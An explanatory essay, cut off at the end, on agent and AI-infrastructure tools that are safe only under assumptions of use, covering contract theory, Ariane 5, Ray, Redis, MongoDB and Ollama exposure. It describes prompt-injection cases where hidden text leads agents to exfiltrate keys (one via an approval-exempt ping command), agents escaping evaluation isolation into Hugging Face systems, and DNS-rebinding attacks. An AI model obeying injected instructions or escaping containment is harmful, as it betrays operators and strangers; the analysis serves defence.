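# Agent Tools That Are Safe Only in the Setting They Were Designed For

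## What it means for a tool to be safe only in its intended setting

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by using tools to run commands, open web pages, read mail and edit files. Programmers usually build one on an agent framework, software that passes the model's decisions to the tools and the results back to the model. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) names OpenClaw, HermesAgent and LangChain as examples.

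An agent tool's intended setting is the network, users, supervision and purpose its maker designed it for. A program that runs commands on one programmer's laptop may need no password, because nobody else can reach it. If someone moves the same program to a public server, anyone who finds it can run commands there. The code is the same, but a condition the maker relied on is no longer true. Such a condition is an assumption of use, and several of the agent security failures of 2025 and 2026 began when one stopped being true. These failures raise the questions of whether it is enough for a maker to write the condition down, and who is responsible for the harm when it is not met.

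### The claim as a conditional

Software engineers have a precise form for a safety claim of this kind. In assume-guarantee reasoning they describe a component by a contract with two parts, an assumption A about the component's surroundings and a guarantee G about its behaviour. The claim is A ⇒ G: if A holds, G holds. Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, give the theory at book length, and Xiao and colleagues apply it to agents. Formally, A and G are sets of behaviours, and a component M satisfies its contract when

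M ⊆ G ∪ Ā

where Ā stands for everything outside A. In words, each thing the component can do either keeps the guarantee or happens where the assumption is false. Their example is an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may pay out, and the guarantee is that the agent stays within the authorised limit.

The second half of that union causes the trouble. Suppose the policy service sends a limit of 10,000 when the true one is 100, and the agent refunds 9,000. The agent has satisfied its contract even though the money is gone. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that any violation of the assumption makes the guarantee "vacuous". So a maker can truthfully report that a tool behaved as specified while a stranger was emptying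 the operator's files. This follows from the form of the claim, not from evasion by the maker, and it is why Xiao and colleagues have their monitor distinguish a failed assumption from a broken guarantee.

A contract also divides the work. The supplier shows that the component delivers G wherever A holds, and the customer sees to it that A does hold. The division is only as good as the customer's knowledge of A, and it leaves open who checks. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that a supplier can verify the guarantee before release, but nobody can settle the assumption until the component has an actual environment. They therefore add an alarm to the contract:

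(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ Alarm)

Requiring a tool to check that it is in its intended setting is easier than building a check that works. In the paper's example, a small program computes distance travelled from lines of time, latitude and longitude, and it is written in two versions, both correct for the agreed format. If a new sensor adds altitude to each line, the first version misreads the altitude as the next time stamp and soon raises an alarm, while the second ignores the extra number. If the line breaks disappear, the first version still works correctly, but the second reads only one point, computes a wrong distance and raises no alarm. A check on the setting catches the departures its programmer thought to describe but misses some harmful ones.

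Bensalem and colleagues would like a small violation of the assumption to weaken the guarantee at most in proportion. That requires a measure of how far one behaviour is from another, which they concede is missing for the material language models handle. This approach also suits assumptions that can be violated by degrees, such as that a robot's corridor is bright enough, better than those that either hold or fail, such as that strangers cannot connect to a server.

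### Ariane 5 flight 501

The standard example of a failed assumption comes from spaceflight. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 launcher veered off its path about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a launcher's attitude and movement. Engineers had carried this system over almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

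The fault was in a function that aligned the unit before launch and did nothing useful after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without realigning the unit, which took 45 minutes or more. That happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5's launch preparation was different and didn't require the feature, but the project kept it so that the two launchers would share software.

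During those 40 seconds the function converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might overflow, but they protected only four because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that the horizontal variable had a large margin of safety, which was true on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number overflowed and the processor shut itself down, as its specification required. The Inquiry Board found that the back-up unit, which ran identical software, had stopped for the same reason one data cycle earlier. An identical spare protects against a part that breaks at random, but not against a false assumption that every copy shares.

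Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argue that the overflow analysis was correct for the Ariane 4 trajectory, and they call the Ariane 5 accident a "reuse specification error". They say the limit was stated in an obscure part of a document but nowhere in the code. They recommend writing it into the code as a precondition that the horizontal value must not exceed a stated maximum. Their argument calls for some caution, because Meyer's company supplied Eiffel, the programming language they recommend for this purpose, and they link to a dissenting analysis by Ken Garlington. They also grant that a project with such tight performance limits would probably have switched the checks off in flight. The precondition would have helped earlier, when testers and reviewers compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory.

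The Inquiry Board found that the partners had jointly decided, at several contractual levels, which variables to protect, and had agreed to leave Ariane 5 trajectory data out of the unit's requirements. The supplier had followed the specification it received. The Board called for better documentation, with a mandatory "declaration of limitation" for every mission-critical device. But its first recommendation was to switch the alignment function off after lift-off. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's public response, adopted this along with tests on simulated real trajectories. With the function off, the safety of the flight no longer depended on the launcher's horizontal speed.

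### Trust boundaries, injected instructions and the parties

In the Ariane case, the assumption concerned only the range of one number. An agent's assumptions are harder to state because its setting includes everyone who can write something the agent will read. They are usually described in terms of a trust boundary, which separates the people, programs and data that a tool obeys or relies on from those it must treat as possibly hostile.

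*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. A developer installs OpenClaw, gives it access to a programming project, and asks it to summarise recent bug reports and update the documentation. Anyone can file a bug report, and one contains hidden instructions to read the file that holds the developer's cloud passwords, send the contents to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's privileges, so each step is an ordinary local action and the commands in the logs look legitimate. The problem is fundamental because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable mark of which is which.

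Such a tool can involve at least three parties besides any attacker: the maker who writes it, an integrator who may build it into another product, and the operator who runs it. One firm can fill all three roles. When the roles are separate, an integrator can make false an assumption that the tool's safety depends on, for instance by putting a local tool behind a public website. This can happen without the maker hearing of the change or the operator knowing that the assumption existed.

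### Six assumptions and how makers carry them

Six assumptions of use recur in the incidents of recent years.

| Assumption about | In the intended setting | It fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the tool | Only machines on a private network connect to it | An operator gives it a public address |
| Who writes its configuration | The owner of the machine chooses the launch command | A hosted service takes the command from its users |
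| Who gives it orders | One trusted person sends it messages | Other people share the same assistant |
| Who watches it | Someone reads each proposed action and can stop it | The tool runs unattended |
| Whether it is isolated | A test range has no route to outside systems | A shared service or a configuration mistake opens one |
| What the user may do | The target's owner has agreed to the attack | A criminal gets hold of the same program |

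The last row covers dual-use tools, which work equally well for authorised security testing and for crime. Unlike the conditions in the other rows, permission depends on an agreement between people, so inspecting the machine or the network would not reveal whether it has been given.

A tool's maker can communicate or enforce an assumption about its setting in several ways. The easiest is to state it in the intended-use documentation, such as manuals, security policies and licence terms, but this doesn't enforce the assumption and reaches only people who read it. An on-screen warning reaches more people, and at a better moment, but still depends on someone acting on it. An enforced default keeps the assumption true until somebody deliberately switches it off. For example, a program may accept connections only from its own machine unless the operator changes a setting. A hard restriction can't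 be switched off, so it also takes the function away from people with a good use for it. A seller can also check customers before handing over the product. When the assumption is that the user has permission to attack a system, this is nearly the only measure with any effect, though it works only while the maker controls who gets a copy.

Part of the difference between a warning and an enforced default can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose a tool is safe only when everyone who can reach it is trusted, and 20,000 of its 100,000 installations are on machines with a public address. The first version accepts connections from anywhere without a password and displays a warning. If 60 per cent of the operators of those machines act on the warning, 8,000 systems, or 8 per cent of all installations, remain outside the intended setting.

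In the second version, the tool accepts only local connections until an operator enables remote access. Suppose that 5,000 of the 20,000 operators want remote access and enable it, and that 60 per cent of them, as before, add a password. That leaves 2,000 unsafe systems. The gain comes entirely from the 15,000 operators who had no use for remote access and are now safe without having read anything. If all 20,000 had wanted it, the second version would also have left 8,000 systems unsafe. An enforced default therefore helps most where few people need what it blocks, and real figures on this exist for the databases Redis and MongoDB and the model server Ollama. "Unsafe" here means only that the safety claim no longer covers the system, and the example doesn't estimate how many of the unsafe systems an attacker would find.

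### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a maker cannot avoid these problems by making the language model itself behave well in every setting. Their main example is the phishing email, a message that lures its reader to a harmful link. The email is malicious because of the page behind the link, which the model is never given, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The attacker chooses how much of the context to provide. The same reasoning applies to attack tools, because a request to probe a network for weaknesses does not establish whether the network's owner consented.

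McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally judge a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather, whereas work on the most advanced AI models typically looks at factors beyond any particular application. Bensalem and colleagues add that one can determine whether a plan fits the user's wishes before the agent looks at the world, but not whether the agent may safely act in that world.

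Narayanan and Kapoor apply their claim mainly to misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents and prompt injection. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual abuse images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Cullen O'Keefe, replying in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not call work on the model useless. The disagreement that matters here is more about liability. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if safety were a property of the model, a company would be liable for harm only when the model's guarantees failed. Without that rule, they find allocating liability "extremely messy" and offer only a start on it. They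 suggest monitoring and reporting duties for whoever hosts a model, and briefly cite the legal principle that the burden should fall on the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

The computer security paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Fernandes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating an agent's model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs. Separate software would check each action against an explicit policy before it takes effect. The policy has to change with the agent's task, and the paper describes deriving it reliably from plain-language instructions as an open research problem. In one of the paper's cases, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and send them out through ping, a harmless-looking network command. Claude Code required human approval for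 many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but ping was on its list of exempt commands. The case supports the paper's view that the model could not be relied on to ignore the instructions, and it also shows that the approval check outside the model was incomplete.

The best reply is that a model should still behave well when the other layers fail. In the bug-report scenario, a model that ignored the hidden text would have left the passwords alone, however much authority the framework had given it. Fernandes and colleagues accept that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks. They object only to relying on those defences alone, because persistent attackers have kept finding ways past them. But they also have to account for an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running internal evaluations with some model-level safeguards disabled, got around their isolation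 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They take the incident as a reason to build containment properly, covering every shared service and indirect route. That seems right but incomplete. Anyone who disables a model's safeguards because the test environment is isolated has made that isolation an assumption of use, and has removed part of what would have limited the damage if the isolation failed.

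## Ray: cluster software built for private networks

Ray is an open-source program built on the assumption that strangers cannot connect to it. It spreads AI work across computers, so a company can prepare data, train a model or serve it to customers on anything from one machine to thousands. The company Anyscale developed it from work at the University of California, Berkeley. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* reports more than 237 million downloads, and Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* lists OpenAI, Spotify, Uber and Netflix among its users. Like an agent framework, Ray turns the instructions it receives into commands on a real machine, though it is not itself an agent.

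### Why Ray runs whatever it receives

A Ray cluster is a group of computers that work together. One of them, the head node, keeps track of the others and hands out work. To train a model, a programmer sends the head node a job, which is a command together with the code it needs, and Ray runs it on machines with free processors. Ray's purpose is therefore to run other people's code. Its *Security* page says that "Ray faithfully executes code that is passed to it", whether the code is an experiment or a rootkit (software that hides an intruder).

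Users submit jobs through the Jobs API, which shares a network port with Ray's dashboard, the web page where they monitor the cluster. Before November 2025, Ray could not require a password on that port. This gave nobody new privileges on a closed network, because the company's firewall blocked outside connections and engineers who submitted jobs from inside already had permission to run code on those machines.

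Now suppose the operator gives the head node a public address. A stranger can send the same kind of request as the engineer, and Ray runs the stranger's command with Ray's own privileges. The command can read the passwords stored on that machine. It can also get a list of the other machines from Ray and send a job to each of them. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that attackers spread through whole clusters this way in 2025. None of these steps needs a programming error, because Ray handles the stranger's requests exactly as it handles the engineer's.

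### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

Researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox found the missing check in August 2023, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. On 28 November it entered the CVE catalogue, the public numbered list of known software flaws. It was one of five flaws in Ray that Bishop Fox, the firm Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex had reported. On 30 November, Anyscale replied in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had already fixed four of the five, and that it called them bugs rather than vulnerabilities because of what Ray was designed to do.

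Anyscale did not change the fifth, the open Jobs API. MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), records the company's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment". Anthropic later responded similarly to a report about its Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, saying that the behaviour was expected.

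The same entry carries a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The score is so high because the attack is easy, works over a network, needs neither an account nor any action by a victim, and gives the attacker full control. All of this is true of a Ray cluster that the attacker can reach. Anyscale and CISA hardly disagreed about how the software behaved, but Anyscale objected that no attacker should be able to reach a cluster. In contract terms, the company held that the assumption had failed and the guarantee had not, while the score measured the damage once the assumption was false.

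Anyscale had at least documented this assumption. Ray's *Security* page makes "platform providers", who supply the computers, responsible for a sufficiently controlled network, and programmers responsible for sending Ray only code they trust. But Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, reported in March 2024 that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing clusters, encouraged people to make the dashboard listen on every network interface. That setting doesn't expose a machine to the internet by itself, but it does when combined with a forwarded port or a public address. Oligo found ready-made deployment files that combined them.

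### What the "disputed" label means for a company that scans

MITRE's entry is tagged "disputed". Oligo explains that the tag means the CVE programme takes no side in the disagreement, which may be over accuracy, completeness or whether the behaviour is a security flaw at all. Security teams could learn what they need to know from the entry, but few read entries one by one. Instead, they run a scanner, a program that compares the software a company has installed with a database of known flaws and lists the matches.

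A disputed flaw can be missing from that list for several reasons. Many scanners ignore disputed entries, according to Oligo. The database may also lack the entry, as Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database did when Oligo checked it in March 2024. Google has since added an entry, *CVE-2023-48022*, but it lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, the two that the original report named. GitLab's advisory database lists every version up to 2.49.2. Users could not turn on authentication until version 2.52.0, so a scanner that matched OSV's two version numbers exactly would have passed dozens of releases with the same open interface.

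Oligo sells an alternative to scanners, so it has a commercial interest in their limits, but anyone can check the gaps in the databases. Flagging every copy of Ray would also have had drawbacks. It would have raised a critical alarm at companies whose clusters were properly closed off, and a scanner could not have recommended anything to install instead. GitLab's entry lists no available solution. The danger to a cluster depends on whether an outsider can connect to it, which a list of installed versions does not show. A company has to test the connection from outside, and Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend an open-source tool that checks for accidental exposure.

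### Counting the ShadowRay attacks

Oligo dated the earliest trace of an attack campaign it named ShadowRay to 5 September 2023, twelve weeks before the catalogue entry appeared. The trace was a command in a cluster's job history that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine back to the attacker that lets the attacker run further commands. On other clusters, the attackers installed cryptocurrency miners, the first of which Oligo dated to 21 February 2024. The compromised machines also held passwords for production databases and keys to accounts at OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe.

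The number of systems the attackers took is less clear than the headlines of March 2024 suggested. Oligo's report opens with "thousands" of exposed servers that attackers had already compromised, but further down it puts the number of compromised clusters it had found at "hundreds". Both could be right, since a cluster contains many machines, but Oligo does not reconcile them. The evidence of compromise was direct, because the dashboards were open and the researchers could read the intruders' commands in the job histories. The firm's estimate that the machines might be worth almost a billion dollars is much less certain. It rests on cloud rental prices of up to $858,480 a year per machine, and at that top price a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The estimate measures the value of the equipment, not the victims' losses. MITRE's *ShadowRay* entry dates the campaign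 from September 2023 to March 2024, but it cites Oligo for those dates and so does not confirm them independently.

The second campaign came to light in early November 2025. Lumelsky and Elbaz, who also work at Oligo, found different attackers using the same open interface and distributing their programs through GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code. GitLab removed the account on 5 November. By 10 November the attackers were working from GitHub, a rival site, and when GitHub took down their repository on 17 November, they opened another the same day. Some evidence suggested that they had been active since September 2024. They limited their processor use to about 60 per cent so the owners would not notice, and they shut down rival miners on the same machines.

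For this campaign, Lumelsky and Elbaz report how many servers were exposed but not how many were compromised. They put the exposed total at "over 200,000" in one place and "more than 230,000" in another. Their charts come from Shodan, a search engine for devices reachable from the internet. A Shodan match means that something at an address responds as a Ray dashboard would, and they acknowledge that some matches are honeypots, decoys set up to attract attackers. Of the real servers, they confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised.

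The growth since 2024 is uncertain too. The text compares 230,000 servers with "the few thousand" of the first investigation, while a chart caption calls the increase tenfold, which would imply a starting figure of about 20,000. The two reports establish that exposure was common in 2024 and had grown a good deal by late 2025, while the written warning was in place. They do not show what share of exposed clusters attackers entered.

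### An attack on a machine that was not exposed

A different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, showed that a private network might not keep strangers out, although the dispute had rested on the assumption that it would. Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, describes the attack. A developer running Ray on a laptop opens a malicious web page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement. Because the browser is on the same laptop, a script in the page can try to send requests to Ray from inside the network boundary.

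Ray's programmers had foreseen this and made Ray reject any request whose User-Agent header, the line with which a browser identifies itself, began with "Mozilla". But Firefox and Safari allow a script to change that line. Browsers also stop a page from one site interfering with another, but the attackers got around this with DNS rebinding. They made their own site's name point to the laptop, so the browser treated Ray as part of the site it was already visiting. The script could then submit a job, which Ray ran.

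Here the operator had done nothing the documentation advised against. Anyscale did not dispute this flaw and fixed it in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. CISA added it to its list of flaws under active attack on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) gives its severity as 9.4. Ray was evidently safe only if the network was closed and no program inside it passed on requests from outsiders, as web browsers routinely do.

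### From no authentication to a required token

On 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo published its second report, Anyscale changed course and announced built-in authentication for Ray. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called authentication "a missing layer" in Ray's security and noted that Anyscale's own services already had it. All the machines and users of a cluster share a secret token, and Ray rejects any request without it. This also stops the browser attack, because a script from another site can't read or guess the token.

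Saglam's announcement described the feature as "opt-out", meaning on unless the user turns it off, but it shipped with "disabled" as the default mode, as Ray's *Token Authentication* page for developers shows. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks software flaws, issued a separate advisory against version 2.52.0 because of that default, with a severity of 9.3. In December 2025 MITRE added a sentence to the older entry noting that customers could now choose to use tokens within the controlled environment, but it kept the "disputed" tag.

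As late as 19 August 2026, Saglam described tokens as opt-in. Ray's documentation for the current version and the version in development describes what has changed since then and what comes next.

| Ray version | What happens if the user changes nothing |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Ray has no token authentication to turn on |
| From 2.52.0 | Token authentication exists but is off |
| From 2.59 | A script that starts a cluster on its own machine creates a token and uses it. A head node started from the command line uses a token if it finds one; otherwise it starts without authentication and logs a warning |
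| From 2.61 | Every cluster requires a token, and a head node that has none does not start |

Ray thus turns authentication on by default today only for a new cluster that a script starts on one machine. Version 2.59 mainly protects developers with laptops, the targets of the browser attack, but the ShadowRay intruders went after clusters on servers. An operator who starts a head node on a server from the command line without a token still gets an open cluster and a warning in the log. Version 2.61, which the current documentation treats as an upgrade to prepare for, will enforce authentication by default. An operator will still be able to run such a cluster without authentication, but will have to set its mode to "disabled" on each machine and each client. A machine with the wrong setting will get an error instead of an open connection.

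### Whether the token duplicates the operator's job

Anyscale had reasons for its original position. A cluster needs a closed network even with a token, because Ray sends the token unencrypted over ordinary web connections, it never expires, and everyone who holds it has the same power over the cluster. Ray's *Security* page still says that tokens are no substitute for a controlled network. Tokens also add work, since an operator must copy the same one to every machine, and a machine without it cannot join. Oligo criticized Anyscale but accepted that adding authentication was complex and might break existing installations. Anyscale had also told users in 2023 where Ray was safe, so an operator who then put it on a public address had ignored a clear instruction.

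Yet many of these operators do not seem to have known that there was anything to ignore. Industry experts whom Oligo asked about the flaw were unaware that the dashboard could accept jobs at all. Most people who install Ray are machine learning specialists, and those who copied a deployment file from the project had some reason to think its settings were safe. From March 2024 at the latest, Anyscale also had public evidence that operators were not meeting the written condition. By then, the makers of the databases Redis and MongoDB had already changed their network defaults. Anyscale took another twenty months to offer a token, and longer to begin turning it on.

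The objection that a token duplicates the firewall is also weaker than it sounds, because the two fail for different reasons, unlike Ariane 5's two identical units. An operator can open a port by mistake without publishing the token, and the browser attack gets past the firewall but not the token. For an operator with a well-run network, the token adds only a little protection.

Protection can sit outside Ray, as Anyscale argued it should, and still be supplied automatically. Red Hat did this in version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, its platform that includes Ray. The platform applies network rules to every Ray cluster a customer creates, blocking traffic from outside the cluster, and adds authentication. This keeps Ray's assumption of a private network true even if customers never read Ray's documentation, but it helps only Red Hat's customers. Anyscale's new default will reach more people, though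 only as they upgrade. When CISA set its three-day deadline in August 2026, the version that blocked the browser attack had been available for almost nine months.

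## Redis, MongoDB and Ollama: what changing a default achieves

Ray's token requirement is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. Developers had much the same argument in 2015 about Redis, a widely installed database. Redis changed its default the next year, and its author counted the results. Ollama, which runs language models on the user's own computer, accepts only local connections by default, but thousands of its servers are still open to the internet.

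### Refusing access unless someone grants it

Such changes follow the principle of "fail-safe defaults", which holds that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) use the term in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and credit E. Glaser with suggesting the principle in 1965. They argue that if a programmer forgets to grant a permission, the mistake comes to light quickly because a legitimate user can't get in and complains. When a system allows access by default, a forgotten restriction goes unnoticed because everything still works. A database open to the internet works normally for its owner, who therefore has no reason to check who else can reach it.

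Safety engineers have a similar order of preference for machinery. They remove a hazard if they can, put a guard in front of it if they can't, and use warning labels only for what remains, because a guard also protects people who are in a hurry or never saw the manual. But Saltzer and Schroeder list another principle, "psychological acceptability", which requires protection to be easy enough that people use it routinely. A default that refuses access no longer protects anyone if users find it a nuisance and remove it.

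### Redis and its protected mode

Redis holds data in a computer's memory so that other programs, often on other machines, can access it quickly. Its lead developer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, published a blog post about its security on 3 November 2015, according to Whitesmith's *Is your redis server safe?*. He described Redis as "totally insecure" if untrusted clients could connect, and left it to users to keep them out. The Redis security page had long carried the same warning. He put 99.99 per cent of Redis's uses inside closed environments and saw little sense in adding complexity for the rest. But he acknowledged that many Redis servers were on the internet, mostly because nobody had bothered to set up a firewall or a password, and not because anyone needed to connect from outside.

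To show what this meant, he broke into his own laptop from another machine. Redis let any client choose the folder and file name under which it saved its data. He put a login key into the database and had Redis save the data as the file that lists which keys may log in. The login program skipped the garbage around the key and let him in after "like five seconds". Other people then used the method on real servers, and he put errors into the published commands to slow them down. Haber (2015) wrote in *3 Critical Points about Security*, on the Redis company's blog, that reports of breaches had risen, in all likelihood because of the post. The attacks of that winter are therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the old default had been before he published the method.

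A line in the sample configuration file already restricted Redis to the local machine, but users who found that their other machines couldn't connect would delete it and restart Redis, which opened the database to everyone. In the post, he thought it "impossible" to make Redis both easy to use by default and resistant to big mistakes of this kind.

Protected mode, added in version 3.2 in 2016, came closer than he had expected. It applies when the operator has set neither a password nor a listening address. Redis then serves only programs on its own machine and sends everyone else an error message that explains why and lists several ways to allow access. An operator who deletes the listening-address line and restarts now sees this message when trying to connect from another machine, instead of getting an open database.

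A few months later, antirez reported in *An Overview of Redis Security* that Shodan listed 8,786 Redis servers, of which 2,426 returned the protected-mode error. He identified 2,429 of the servers as running version 3.2, and three of those were open.

He gave no count from before the change, so the comparison is between versions, not dates. Publicity can't account for the 2,426 servers, even though many operators had heard by then that Redis was dangerous. Every one of those servers answered connections from the internet with neither a password nor a listening address set, a configuration that the previous version would have left open. Their operators hadn't acted on any warnings they had read, but the new default protected the servers anyway. The figure of three is less reliable, because people who install a new version in its first months may often be trying it out. Operators of working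 systems, who have other machines to connect and so a reason to switch the protection off, may upgrade later.

The remaining 6,357 servers, nearly three quarters of the total, did not return the error. Some may have asked for a password. The rest ran versions without protected mode. According to an edition of the Redis company's newsletter, its programmers would not add protected mode to those versions because it broke existing deployments.

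### The MongoDB ransom wave

MongoDB, another database, once accepted connections from any address without a password by default. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransom, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). The company behind MongoDB later changed the default so that the database accepted connections only from the local machine.

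That number shows how much harm an open default can do, but it is a poor measure of what the new default achieved because it counts victims, not exposed servers. Even a steep fall in exposed servers afterwards would be hard to attribute to the new default, since the attacks had just given 27,000 owners a strong reason to close or abandon their databases, and other owners could read about the attacks in the news. Elasticsearch, which companies use to search their own data, also turned security on by default only after thefts and ransom attacks. According to LeakIX, the makers in all these cases first respond that their software is for trusted networks, then change the default once there has been enough damage.

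Ollama already has the default that MongoDB adopted after the ransom wave. Its FAQ gives the default address as 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to reach itself, so LeakIX isn't quite right to put Ollama at the start of this sequence. But Ollama has no password on that local interface. Once an operator changes OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, which stands for every network address the machine has, anyone who can reach the machine can run its models. A stranger can also delete them, as *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* points out, or create a model with their own instructions.

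### How many Ollama servers are open

The largest published scan of Ollama hosts is *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS and the internet-mapping company Censys. It recorded 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. This total is cumulative, and 36 per cent of the hosts appeared only once. About 23,000 persistent hosts accounted for most of the observations. Because home connections can change address, the total may also include the same machine several times.

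Other counts differ enormously, largely because of method. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* found candidates through Shodan and then tested whether each one required a login. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated Cisco's Shodan search seven months later, while LeakIX used its own scanner. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) repeats a figure from the security firm Cyera, and *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a scan by another firm, Rapid7.

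| Source | Date | What the number covers | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Matches for a Shodan search | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days of scanning | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers that answered without a password | 12,269 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Matches for the same Shodan search | Over 25,000 |
| ThaiCERT, from Cyera | May 2026 | Servers exposed to the internet | Over 300,000 |
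| Cornelißen, from Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open servers in a single scan | 7,675 |

Only the two Shodan searches are directly comparable, and they show a 22-fold rise. Part of the rise is probably due to Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama, as *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* acknowledges. Some growth would be no surprise, since Sabin (2026) reported in *Companies are building with AI* that Censys found 63 per cent more AI-related infrastructure exposed after nine months. But the number of exposed servers may have risen only because more servers are running. Judging the default requires knowing the share of installations that are exposed, and the number of installations is uncertain. If a million machines ran Ollama, 1.2 per cent would be exposed by LeakIX's count and 30 per cent by Cyera's.

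Firmer evidence shows that strangers find the open servers. Rapid7 read the list of models on each of the 7,675 servers it studied and found signs of outsiders on 4,209, or 55 per cent. On 3,091 of them someone had left a marker, such as a model with "beacon" in its name, sometimes together with the server's own address. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, so nobody seems to have checked those lists for months. On 55 servers the names contained encoded paths to password files and the like, which shows that the intruders wanted those files but not that they got them.

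SentinelLABS is most worried about the 48 per cent of the hosts it studied that advertised tool-calling, which agents depend on. A model with tool-calling can generate a request to run a command, but another program has to run it, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that a stranger could execute commands on half of these machines.

### How a container or a guide undoes the default

Many people install Ollama in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs and gives it a small private network. Ollama has to accept connections from outside the container, or even the host computer couldn't reach the models. Access from other machines therefore depends on which of the host's ports lead into the container. Ollama's Docker guide and a container example in its FAQ both connect a port with the option `-p 11434:11434`. Cornelißen explains that Docker, the usual program for running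 containers, opens such a port to other machines too by default. Blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall, doesn't help, because Docker routes the traffic around it. The longer form `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` would keep the port local. An operator who uses the short form on a machine with a public address has an open server, without having changed OLLAMA_HOST or ignored an instruction.

Other operators do change the setting, often because a guide tells them to. Drupal's *How to set up a provider*, a guide for users of a program that manages websites, tells them to open the port in the firewall and then start Ollama on 0.0.0.0. *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), from the hosting company centron, explains that with the default in place, a second machine gets "connection refused" however its owner configures it. The guide warns that the change puts an interface without a login on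 the network, and then explains how to lock the server down. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* finds most hosting companies less careful and holds them immediately accountable because they advertise rented servers for running models, mostly without security advice.

The default of accepting only local connections fits rented servers worst, because their owners nearly always connect from somewhere else and are shut out along with strangers. Amazon's cloud and three European hosting companies accounted for 4,097 of LeakIX's 12,269 servers, about a third. SentinelLABS traced 56 per cent of its hosts to the networks of telecom companies, which include home internet providers, so LeakIX goes too far in concluding that the people running these servers are not hobbyists on home networks.

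An integrator, rather than the user, can also undo the default. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that one Windows setup of NVIDIA's NemoClaw exposed Ollama's interface without a login. A malicious web page could then use DNS rebinding, which also worked against Ray, to plant lasting instructions in the model.

### The makers' objections

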